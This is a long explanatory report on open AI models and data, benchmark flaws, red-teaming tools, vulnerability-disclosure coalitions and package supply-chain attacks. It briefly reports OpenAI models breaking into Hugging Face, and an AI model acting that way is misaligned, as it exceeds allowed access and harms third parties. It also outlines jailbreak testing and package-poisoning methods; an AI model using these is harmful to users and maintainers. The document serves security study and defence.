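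Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used probes to look for the preference-training pairs behind a model's harmful responses. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that after the team removed the flagged pairs and repeated the training, the model gave significantly fewer harmful responses. Goodfire could have found the harmful behavior from the weights alone, but it needed the training data to find the pairs that caused it.

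Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built two tools, SURF and TURF. SURF looks for odd behaviour using only a model's answers, so it can also test closed models. For example, it might find that a model rejects true statements when a question has a particular format. TURF traces the behaviour to examples in the training data, so outsiders can use it only if the developer has published that data.

Removing the suspect data doesn't always work. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers took an OLMo checkpoint from before its final training and used several methods, including variants of Goodfire's, to identify the examples responsible for various broad behaviours. Retraining without those examples often helped less than removing examples at random. The fault Goodfire studied had a specific trigger, whereas a general tendency such as flattery may draw on so much of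 the data that removing a small part makes little difference. The later team could test these methods harder because it had access to the same open models.

Methods developed on open models may also help closed developers. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* claims to predict which behaviours training on a set of preference pairs will strengthen, before the training is run. A company could use this method on its private data. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* uses Olmo's checkpoints to track how the values the model expresses change during post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

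But repeating the training is expensive. After releasing Olmo 3, Ai2 continued one stage of the larger model's training for another 21 days on 224 graphics processors, or about 113,000 processor-hours. At $2 per processor-hour, this would cost about $226,000. Goodfire limited its work to one stage of a much smaller model's training. A rerun can test an explanation of a fault, but it can't prove that the published weights came from the published data, because it won't reproduce the weights exactly.

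### Harmful material in a public dataset

Outsiders can also check a dataset without examining a model. LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022, is a list of links to about five billion images, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

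The Stanford researchers relied mainly on digital fingerprints of images that child-protection organisations had already identified. This spared them from viewing the material, but their count is a minimum because images not yet identified have no fingerprint on record. LAION withdrew the dataset and issued a cleaned version in August 2024. It could not recall the models that developers had already trained on the original, and nobody could list them all.

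Openness made the discovery possible, but it had also made the links available to anyone for more than a year and a half. Closed developers also gather images from the web, and no outsider can run the same comparison on their data.

### Shared tests

Most outside checks test only the model, not its training data. Testers give many models the same problems and use shared tools so that others can repeat the test. One of the most widely used tools is Inspect, an open-source program that the UK's AI Security Institute released in 2024. Whoever writes a test supplies the problems, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a scoring rule. The Institute maintains Inspect, and outside researchers contribute ready-made tests to a companion collection that the Institute set up with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Maintainers review the contributions.

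Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a check that uses some of Inspect's tools. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects and that programmers later fixed. For each problem, Epoch AI puts a copy of the project from before the fix in an isolated environment without internet access, and deletes the project's later history, where the model could look up the answer. The model reads the report, runs commands and edits files until it stops or uses up its budget. Automated tests then check whether the repair works.

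In February 2026 Epoch AI gave models better tools and larger budgets, and their performance improved significantly. A model's score therefore depends partly on its tools and budget, so two organisations can report different results for the same model without either making a mistake.

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests whether a chat model gives harmful answers. Companies and academic researchers develop it together. Its prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Other models judge the answers, and the grade depends on how often the tested model fails compared with reference models. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts for practice and keeps the rest secret so that developers can't train on them. In the first results, in December 2024, the only model with the lowest grade was a version of OLMo, a research model from Ai2, even though it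 was open to inspection. In October 2025, a trial version of a further test showed that most models did worse when the prompts used known tricks for getting round safeguards.

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Garak, an open-source tool that NVIDIA maintains with outside contributors, automates some of this work. It sends a model batches of known attacks, and small programs called detectors check each reply for signs that the attack worked. The shop's engineers could run it on their assistant overnight. But it covers only the attacks that somebody has written into it. Its users also don't have to publish what they find, so it is hard to say how many faults it has exposed in recent models.

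### When the test itself is wrong

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a carefully checked test. Its creators had 93 software developers review 1,699 problems from an earlier set, three to a problem, and kept 500. OpenAI released the test in August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*), and AI companies then routinely quoted their scores on it.

In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for a coding benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. It had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). One problem asks for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, but its tests fail any solution that lacks a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4%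 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and OpenAI did not audit the 362 problems outside its sample. Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

As part of the audit, OpenAI also looked for signs that models had already seen the answers by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three reproduced details they must have learned in training. Given only one problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the description and the human fix, including line numbers.

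These two defects are worse together than alone. A model that has memorized the human fix can write a function called `get_annotation`, while a model that programs better but has never seen the fix will probably fail. If all 82 problems are impossible without such knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so any further gains would have reflected memorization more than skill.

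OpenAI has a stake in this test because its own models compete on it. But the problems are public, so anyone can look up the missing function name and confirm the complaint. That openness also spoiled the test, because the problems and fixes come from public code that developers use for training. A secret test avoids this, but outsiders can't search it for unfair questions. OpenAI now favours privately written tests. It first recommended a public alternative, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less contamination, but withdrew that advice in July 2026.

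### What developers disclose

If developers disclosed how far their training data overlaps with the tests they report, nobody would need to probe their models to find out. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that none of the 13 companies it examined did so adequately. The Index covers developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use. The topics include direct third-party access to training data, water consumption and protection for whistleblowers. A high score means that a company tells the public a lot, not that its model is secure or that anyone has verified what the company says.

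| Developers | Weights of the scored model | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, AI21 Labs | Open | 81 |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta | Open | 30 |
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer, xAI | Closed | About 35 |

The average for closed developers is calculated from the overall average of 40.69. The five open developers average about 50, but much of their lead comes from IBM, which scored 95. The other four average 39. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, both below the average for closed developers.

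The Index's overall average fell to 40, from 58 in 2024. Stricter criteria may explain part of the fall, but companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%. The Brazilian magazine Exame still reported these scores as current in October 2026, in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The Index did not score Ai2 or EleutherAI, so its results do not cover the most open developers.

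### Who has actually looked

Publishing 3.2 billion documents lets outsiders check them, but one person reading a document a minute would need about 6,000 years to finish. In practice, outsiders search for something they already suspect or run a program that flags unusual documents, and the rest of the data goes unread.

There is no good count of how often independent researchers use open releases to find hidden problems. In November 2026 Ai2 cited four cases in which they had done so with its releases. These concerned unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of a model's reasoning, and the reuse of human-written text. Ai2 chose these as examples, so the total is higher, but it also had an incentive to pick the most impressive ones.

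The time faults stay in public view is easier to establish. OLMo 2 had been available for about 15 months when researchers published the fault in its preference training. The delay was 18 months for SWE-bench Verified, 21 months for LAION-5B and two years for Heartbleed. Four cases are too few for an average, and they leave out every fault that nobody has found, but they don't support the idea that publication brings prompt inspection.

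Most of the people who check models and data are professional researchers, and they study the models they can get access to. Aravind Krishnan, who studies how to make models forget particular facts, told Ai2 that such studies are "either infeasible or irrelevant" without models like Olmo. But Olmo 3 is small by current standards, and a fault in its training data may not be present in the much larger closed models that most people use.

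Developers of closed models can instead give chosen outsiders access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that assess AI systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the four will receive checkpoints, source code and training data as each assessment requires. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

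These assessors have a contract and a deadline, so somebody will look, whereas Ai2 can't guarantee that anyone will examine the data it publishes. But if Goodfire traces a fault in an OpenAI model to particular training examples, other researchers won't be able to check the finding by retraining the model without those examples.

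## Do industry alliances get flaws in shared code fixed?

Heartbleed stayed in OpenSSL for two years because too few people were reading the code. The project's developers now struggle with the number of reports instead. They used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month, but by August 2026 they were receiving roughly 70, according to *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026). Somebody who knows the code has to decide whether each reported flaw is real, how serious it is, and how to fix it without breaking the programs that rely on OpenSSL. If judging each message takes two hours, the monthly work has grown from 18 hours to 140, most of a full-time job, before anyone writes a fix.

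AI tools caused the increase, and at first most of the reports they produced were worthless. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In January 2026 he ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws, because of a flood of low-quality AI-generated reports. Christopher Robinson is chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. In TFiR's interview *AI Finds Open Source Vulnerabilities in Hours*, he says the reports began to improve in January or February and by summer were almost as good as a seasoned researcher's. He also says that Stenberg has changed his mind and now views the tools favorably.

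Better reports did not reduce the load on maintainers, because they have to act on true reports and can discard only false ones. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the private security mailing list for its kernel (the core of the system) "almost entirely unmanageable". Researchers were running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same flaws.

The overload may come in waves. Ondřej Surý works on BIND 9, software that translates website names into numerical addresses. He told The Indian Express, in *Who keeps the internet running*, that reports rose sharply this year and then returned to normal, and that very few were serious. A new model may find flaws that earlier tools missed, and a project may then receive fewer reports until the next model comes out.

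### Can AI do the fixing too?

For its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA, the US military's research agency, planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects. Competing teams built systems to find and repair the flaws without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted, and wrote patches for 11.

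These are good results, but the organisers' tests only decided whether a patch for a planted flaw worked. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the patch, and will get the complaints if it breaks something two years later. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), told Higgins in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that working with the existing project is the tricky step, because open source has always depended on trust between people.

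In spring 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws. OpenAI opened similar programmes. Robinson says that participants soon had dozens, hundreds or potentially thousands of findings and no agreed way to pass them on. The range is very wide, and a finding is not yet a confirmed flaw. But Robinson's account fits what Quincy Castro, the security chief of the software company Chainguard, told Poireault. Castro said banks had approached his company because they were finding flaws they weren't equipped to fix.

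The most quoted figure comes from Varun Badhwar, chief executive of Endor Labs, which sells software-security tools. In a June announcement by the Linux Foundation (2026), he said that of the thousands of validated open-source flaws found in recent months, "fewer than 5% have been patched". He gave no source or exact period, and he has a commercial interest in making the problem look large.

Even if the figure is right, a low share of fixed flaws during a surge of discoveries shows that fixes are behind, but not how many flaws will stay open. Suppose researchers confirm ten flaws a day for 90 days, and maintainers fix each flaw exactly 86 days after its confirmation. On day 90, they will have fixed only the flaws from the first four days, which is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. Yet no flaw will have waited longer than the 90 days that researchers have traditionally given a project before they publish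 the flaw.

### Who does what, and who pays

At least five new initiatives to secure open-source software appeared between May and July 2026, adding to several older bodies. The table covers the main ones.

| Body | Run by | Paid for by | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF | Linux Foundation | Member companies | Guidance, training, standards and tools |
| Alpha-Omega | Linux Foundation | AI and technology companies, and the bank Citi | Grants for audits, security staff and fixes |
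| Coalition for Secure AI | OASIS, a standards body | Member companies | Guidance on securing AI systems |
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Members' fees and engineers, with seed money from Alpha-Omega | Checking reports, preparing fixes and coordinating their release |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | NVIDIA at first, the Linux Foundation since September 2026 | Members, who contribute code | Open tools and models for defenders |
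| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | The two companies and their customers | Repaired versions of packages that businesses use |

OpenSSF and the Coalition for Secure AI mostly help people avoid flaws or handle them better. For example, OpenSSF has published a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI, and it maintains a standard for signing models. This is useful, but a maintainer with 70 messages to answer needs someone to help with the work more than another guide.

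Alpha-Omega can pay for some fixes. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage. Alpha-Omega had by then made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million, and AWS credits it with enabling critical fixes in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, and in PyPI. At the same average size, $12.5 million would pay for about 44 more grants, while one of Alpha-Omega's founders spoke of bringing help to hundreds of thousands of projects. Split equally among just the 11,508 packages behind the AI software that Cesarano and Monperrus examined, the money would come to about $1,090 per package.

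Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel developer, said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools are causing for security teams. He expects OpenSSF's staff to be more useful, since they can help maintainers sort incoming reports. More money also can't quickly increase the number of people who know a particular piece of code. Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

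The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched on 27 July 2026 with more than 30 other companies, mainly provides tools. According to SecurityWeek's *Nvidia and Tech Giants Launch AI Security Alliance*, Microsoft is contributing MDASH, a system in which several AI agents look for flaws, debate whether they are real and then test them. NVIDIA's contributions include open models and NOOA, software that makes an agent's actions easier to trace and audit. HPE is working on a way for AI agents to prove their identity cryptographically, and Hugging Face is giving its Safetensors file format for model weights to the PyTorch Foundation. Most of this will help companies secure their own AI systems. MDASH will find more flaws, so by itself it may well add to maintainers' backlogs.

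### Learning from incidents

Members of the Alliance have also proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for information about AI security incidents. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (August 2026) introduced the draft. A company would report an incident or near miss in confidence, and SAFE would notify anyone else affected. Analysts would then look for recurring failures and publish recommendations, along with tests and detection rules that others could reuse.

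The draft's model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since the 1970s. Pilots and air traffic controllers use it to report mistakes, including their own, partly because the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. An industry group cannot promise anything similar, and the draft leaves companies' existing legal obligations in place. A company that fears a lawsuit therefore has less reason to report its mistakes to SAFE than a pilot has to report theirs to NASA.

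SAFE also depends on the right companies joining. The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are not members of the Alliance, and it was OpenAI's models that broke into Hugging Face in July. The misbehaviour that OpenAI's staff had noticed in May was the kind of near miss SAFE is meant to collect, but the company would have had to recognise its importance and choose to report it.

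### One report's route through Akrites

Akrites comes closer than the other alliances to fixing flaws itself. The Linux Foundation announced it in June 2026 with about 20 founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, several security companies, and the banks Citi and JPMorganChase. Each member pays a fee and supplies one to ten engineers.

Suppose one of the banks runs an AI model over a package that reads PDF files, and the model finds that a specially made file can take over the computer. Our shop uses the same package to read its returns policy. In the past, the bank would probably have written directly to the maintainer, and a dozen other companies running similar models might have done the same. With Akrites, the bank sends the report to a single platform. According to Poireault (2026), in *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*, the platform is based on VINCE, a flaw-handling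 system that Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2020.

The report starts at the strictest confidentiality level, called TLP:RED. Only the team assigned to the case can read it, as The Decoder's *Linux Foundation and 20 tech giants launch Akrites to fix open-source flaws* explains. The reason for this caution is easy to put into numbers. If each organisation that knows about a flaw has a probability q of leaking it, and they leak independently, then the chance that at least one of n organisations leaks is

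1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1%, the risk is about 10% for ten organisations and 63% for a hundred. The 1% is only an illustration, but the risk rises quickly with the number of organisations at any realistic value. The founders make the same point without the formula in Akrites' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*.

Next, the team uses language models to help look for duplicates and confirms that the flaw exists. Robinson, who is also Akrites' chief technology officer, had received thousands of reports by August and estimated that about 30% were duplicates. If that share applied to OpenSSL, removing duplicates would cut its 70 monthly messages to 49, still more than five times the old number. Most of the benefit therefore has to come from discarding false reports and preparing fixes.

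Robinson told TFiR that he somewhat prefers open-weight models for this work, partly because he can adapt them and partly because confidential findings don't have to go to an outside service, a reason Hugging Face also gave in July.

Next, the team plans to prepare a patch, as Francis Perron, who directs Akrites' response team, explained on a public security mailing list (Perron, 2026, in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*). By default, the patch will be ready before the team discloses anything, and the team will try to involve the maintainers early. It won't simply pass on scanner output. The maintainer of our PDF package should therefore receive one confirmed report and a proposed patch, which they can accept, change or reject.

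Finally, everyone involved agrees on a release date. Linux distributions already receive fixes early through a private mailing list, so they can prepare and test their packages. One participant in Perron's discussion feared that Akrites would create a rival process. Another replied that the distributions' list covers only this last step. Perron agreed and said Akrites would use the existing channels.

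The flaw is then public, and the shop still has to install the new version. AI lets attackers work out the flaw from the fix much faster. The founders therefore say they will judge Akrites by how many systems have installed a patch rather than by how many patches it publishes. This is the right measure, but it is hard to apply because nobody has a list of everyone who uses a package.

### When there is no maintainer

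If the maintainer of the PDF package stopped answering email years ago, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort" and release the fix itself. Robinson adds that it will look for people to take over abandoned projects in the long term.

It is not clear how this will work in practice, because the missing maintainer probably still controls the package's name on PyPI. Either PyPI transfers the name to Akrites, or Akrites publishes a copy under a new name and every program that depends on the old package has to switch. The promise also covers only the latest version, but abandoned packages are often used in old systems that run old versions.

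Taking over a neglected project is also how the attacker known as "Jia Tan" compromised XZ Utils. Maintainers who remember that case have good reason to be wary of helpful engineers they have never met, so Akrites will have to prove that its people are who they claim to be. Working through a foundation is a real advantage here, because a known organisation with a public address and named staff is easier to check than "Jia Tan" was.

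The platform was due to start accepting automated reports in September 2026, but there seems to be no public account of whether it did, or of any flaw fixed through it. Confidentiality may be part of the reason, since a flaw reported in September could still be under embargo, the agreed period of secrecy before a fix is released. But publishing the total number of completed cases would not reveal confidential details, and without that number outsiders cannot tell whether Akrites works.

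### What happened with PHP

A large repair from the same months is better documented. Roughly 70% of websites run the programming language PHP on their servers, so the shop's own site may well use it. In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws that let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. OpenAI says it coordinated the work, and there is no published evidence so far that Akrites took part.

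The more closely studied flaw occurs when PHP runs out of memory while building a piece of data. PHP then jumps to its clean-up code, which treats the half-built data as complete. An attacker who can influence the data's contents may be able to take control.

PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes their reasons for not fixing it. Some possible fixes would have broken existing programs or given attackers a new way to crash servers, and others would have required changes to many third-party extensions. The security team decides by consensus and could not agree. Nobody had shown that the flaw was dangerous, and the few people who understood that part of PHP had other work. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, has one full-time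 employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*.

On 30 July 2026, at the PHP Foundation's request, researchers from the Californian security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that they found a way to exploit the old flaw 12 days later, on 11 August. Researchers, maintainers, security companies and government agencies then worked on the repair, which required major changes to PHP's core. It came out on 21 October, 71 days after the researchers found the exploit.

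The flaw was already known, and the argument over it had gone on for about two years, until the AI ended it by showing that the flaw was dangerous. The case is decent evidence that outside help can get a difficult repair finished, although fear probably contributed too. Once a working attack existed, the developers had to choose one of the imperfect repairs, with or without help.

The embargo did not hold. News of the flaws appeared on social media and elsewhere on 20 October, two days before the planned release, and the PHP Foundation brought the release forward by a day. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, one of the people responsible apologised. He had wanted to warn others to be ready, and said that his contact had told him there was no embargo, as her contact had told her. The news could leak without either of them meaning harm, because the warning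 about secrecy had been lost as people passed the news on.

A vague leak is more dangerous than it used to be. Surý, who also maintains PHP packages for the Debian and Ubuntu versions of Linux, says that once some details were known, people began using AI to search for the flaws, and it was no longer safe to keep to the schedule. Anil Madhavapeddy argues, in an article summarised by InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), that AI agents can turn public clues into a working attack, so embargoes protect users less than before and projects need to release fixes faster. But in this case the developers had spent 71 days on a change that could break other people's programs, and a hasty version might have done so.

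### From a published fix to a repaired system

When the fix came out, Japan's finance ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, took services offline as a precaution. Many website owners were worse off, because about 73% of the PHP installations on the internet were running versions that no longer receive official support, and the PHP Foundation did not release fixes for them. Surý released patched packages for some of these older versions, though he does much of this maintenance alongside a full-time job.

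This delay is common. Kumari's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* describes a report by IBM and Red Hat that cites a half-life of 358 days for flaws in third-party components, meaning that half are still present almost a year after discovery. If companies remove the same share of the remaining flaws each day, about 6% will be gone after a month and 16% after three months. An attacker who needs a few days to work out what a patch repairs will therefore find most of the affected systems still vulnerable.

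IBM and Red Hat also estimated the cost of a hypothetical flaw in a common Java component. Assuming that it affected 285,000 applications and that each company repaired its own, they put the total at 5.7 million hours of work and $712.5 million, or 20 hours per application at $125 an hour. A shared patch would save the hours engineers spend writing the same fix, but each company would still have to test and install it.

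IBM and Red Hat sell a service for this situation, called Lightwell. It supplies repaired versions of packages, including backports, which are fixes adapted to older versions that a business cannot easily leave. The two companies have put $5 billion into it, 400 times the grants of March 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, Lightwell has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in basic Java libraries since June. That is the most repairs any of the new initiatives has claimed. The figure comes from Red Hat, which has not said how many of the repairs the original projects have accepted and released to everyone.

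### Who gains from knowing first

Customers who pay for Lightwell's premium service can submit a flaw and have it reviewed ahead of others, so a bank that pays can have a repaired package while a shop that doesn't is still waiting for one. Selling faster review is ordinary, and Red Hat says it coordinates its patches with the original projects.

Many of the other members have similar interests. Security companies sell protection against the flaws they learn about, so learning about them earlier improves their products. Chainguard runs a separate coalition called Athena, whose members include Akamai, which sells a filter that blocks attacks on websites. Chainguard supplied data about newly found flaws, and Akamai tested its filter against them and told its customers that they were already protected wherever the data included enough detail about the attack. A filter can protect a website while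 its owner waits for a patch, so this use of the data does some good, but it also gives Akamai advertising that a competitor outside the coalition could not have produced.

The PHP case shows how a member's judgement can conflict with a shared timetable. The PHP Foundation says that Chainguard, a founding member of Akrites, broke the embargo by more than six hours. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he decided to do so after talking to several other researchers. He said he released the fix to the public, not just to his customers, and notified the group immediately. With leaks already circulating, he may have been right that users were safer with the patch, but an embargo is of little use if each company decides for itself when it has ended.

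Operators of critical infrastructure may also get a head start. The founders of Akrites promise to help them install patches before attackers strike, and JPMorganChase's security chief said that fixes should reach them before attackers exploit disclosed flaws. An attack on an unprotected power company could harm many people, so there is a good case for telling it about a flaw before the public. But each additional early recipient raises the risk of a leak, and the shop will always be among the last to hear.

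NVIDIA sells the processors that most AI models run on, and it benefits when thousands of companies run open models themselves instead of renting a few closed ones. The Alliance it founded tells policymakers that broad restrictions on open models would weaken defenders. That argument may be correct, but NVIDIA would have a commercial reason to make it even if it were wrong.

In September 2026 The Next Web reported that NVIDIA had confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and had promised to leave it open. The largest maker of AI processors would then own the main public source of open models. NVIDIA would also have more weight in the Alliance, because it and Hugging Face are two of the five companies named as contributors to the SAFE draft, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. Even if Hugging Face stays open, NVIDIA would be able to see which models people download and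 decide how the hub ranks them, while its competitors' models and chips depend on the same service.

Supporters of these alliances answer that neutral foundations prevent any one company from taking control. NVIDIA handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation on 2 September, about five weeks after launching it. According to Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), the Foundation describes its role as giving competitors a place to work on shared infrastructure. The SAFE draft likewise calls for independent governance, so that no single company controls the findings.

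The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, will hold the Safetensors format, so NVIDIA will not gain control of it by buying Hugging Face. Anyone who dislikes how a foundation runs an open-source project may also copy the code and continue it elsewhere. But the hub's servers, user accounts and download records belong to Hugging Face, are impractical to copy, and are not governed by any foundation.

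The Linux Foundation's neutrality between companies does not extend to policy. It was one of the Alliance's first partners and argues publicly for open weights, a position most of the Alliance's members share. The foundation's corporate members also pay for much of its work. This doesn't make its programmes less useful to maintainers, but regulators should treat its advice on open models as coming from one side of the dispute.

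### Who has a legal duty to fix a flaw

Everything described so far is voluntary, but in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act places the main legal duty on manufacturers, which are companies that sell software or connected devices under their own name. A manufacturer is responsible for the whole product, including open-source parts written by others. It must check those parts before using them and deal with flaws for as long as it supports the product. If it finds a flaw in an open-source part, it must tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written.

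Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to give more detail within 72 hours. Most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act sets lighter rules for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use but do not sell it as a product. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software that it helps to develop, but the authorities cannot fine stewards. The PHP Foundation would probably count as a steward. A volunteer who publishes a package without making a business of it has no duties under the Act.

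This division seems sensible because the companies that earn money from a product carry the risk. A manufacturer that is responsible for a component also has a reason to help maintain it, which Surý thinks businesses should have been doing anyway. But the Act does not require manufacturers to pay maintainers, and a maintainer who has disappeared cannot accept the fix that a manufacturer is obliged to offer. Robinson expects Akrites to help by getting repaired versions to manufacturers sooner.

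Our shop sells shoes, so merely having a website does not make it a manufacturer under the Act. If a company sells the shop an assistant to install on the shop's own servers, that company has the manufacturer's duties. If the shop's engineers build the assistant from free packages for the shop's own use, they have no manufacturer to turn to and have to keep the packages up to date themselves.

The United States has chosen coordination instead. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to receive reports of flaws and speed up their repair. It is meant to create a clearinghouse for open-source software and companies that run critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Treasury and the Defense Department are taking part. The White House says the programme uses existing powers and resources, so it does not appear to give anyone a new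 duty to patch.

Akrites is in talks with Gold Eagle and with European and Japanese officials about working together. A government clearinghouse could reach power companies and banks that a group of volunteers could not. But the Defense Department includes the National Security Agency, which breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, and an unpatched flaw is valuable for both purposes. A maintainer in another country may reasonably want to know who will see a report, and for how long, before sending it to the clearinghouse.

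## How do attackers poison the packages that AI systems depend on?

Updating a package protects users when the new version repairs a mistake, but if an attacker manages to publish a new version, the users who update fastest receive the malicious code first. This happened to LiteLLM, a package for calling different companies' models, in March 2026 and again in October, after its developers had rebuilt the pipeline that makes their releases.

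### Four ways in

Attackers exploit each of the four assumptions behind installing a package: that the engineer meant to request that name, that the registry is the right place to get it, that the uploader had the right to publish it, and that the release contains what the maintainers approved.

| Way in | What the attacker does | Trust it abuses | Control that stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike name | Publishes a package whose name resembles a popular one | The engineer has the right name | A list of approved packages |
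| Private name on a public registry | Publishes a package under a name that a company uses only on its own server | The installer looks in the right place | A rule that fixes which registry each name comes from |
| Stolen account or token | Uploads a release with a maintainer's credentials | Whoever holds the credentials is the maintainer | A second login factor, and credentials that soon expire |
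| Subverted build pipeline | Gets the project's own automation to publish a bad release | The pipeline publishes only approved code | Separate steps, fixed versions of every tool, and approval by a second person |

Publishing a malicious package under a look-alike name takes the least skill. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that most malware on the registry arrives in newly created packages, many with names similar to a familiar one. People create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, so the staff can't read them all. But each victim has to mistype a name or follow a bad recommendation, which limits the damage.

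A second method exploits how installers search for packages. A company may keep a package on its own server and set the installer to search both there and the public registry. If a stranger publishes a package with the same name, the installer may install the stranger's copy. This happened in December 2022 to PyTorch, whose nightly test versions needed a package called torchtriton from PyTorch's own server. Somebody registered that name on the public registry, PyPI, and for five days people who installed the test version on Linux got a program that copied files from their machines, including private keys for logging in to other computers. PyTorch renamed the dependency and put an empty package on PyPI to reserve the new name.

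Attackers can reach far more people by stealing a publisher's credential, because the publisher's package already has users. PyPI has required a second login factor from publishers since the start of 2024. But a project can also publish with a token, a long password that lets a program upload releases without the second factor. Anyone who copies the token can upload releases too.

In December 2024, attackers took control of the pipeline at Ultralytics, which makes widely used image-recognition software. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook attributes the attack to script injection, in which the project's automation on GitHub treated text from an outsider as a command. The resulting releases mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. After Ultralytics published a clean version, the attackers used an old token that nobody had cancelled to release two more malicious versions.

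### Harm before the first use

Malicious code in a package can run even if the shop's assistant never uses the package, and even if the package is only a transitive dependency. Some installers run a package's set-up script. Python also reads certain small files in its package folder each time it starts, and carries out any instructions in them. These files have legitimate uses, such as telling Python where to find more code, but attackers can put malicious code in them or in the set-up script.

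The two malicious versions of LiteLLM released in March ran their malware in different ways. Version 1.82.7 hid it in LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes requests on to model providers, so it harmed only people who loaded the proxy. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads when it starts. According to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, installing that version was enough to run the malware, because the installer is itself a Python program. A copy of Python that was already running would not normally read the new file, but the next program to start Python would, possibly seconds later on a developer's machine.

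Trying a new release on a test machine first therefore doesn't protect the test machine, which may hold more valuable credentials than the shop's public website. A developer's laptop typically stores keys for the company's code, cloud servers and databases, and a build machine may also be able to publish releases. Machines used for AI work also hold keys for model providers and rented graphics processors, which a thief can use at once to run models at the victim's expense, a practice called LLMjacking.

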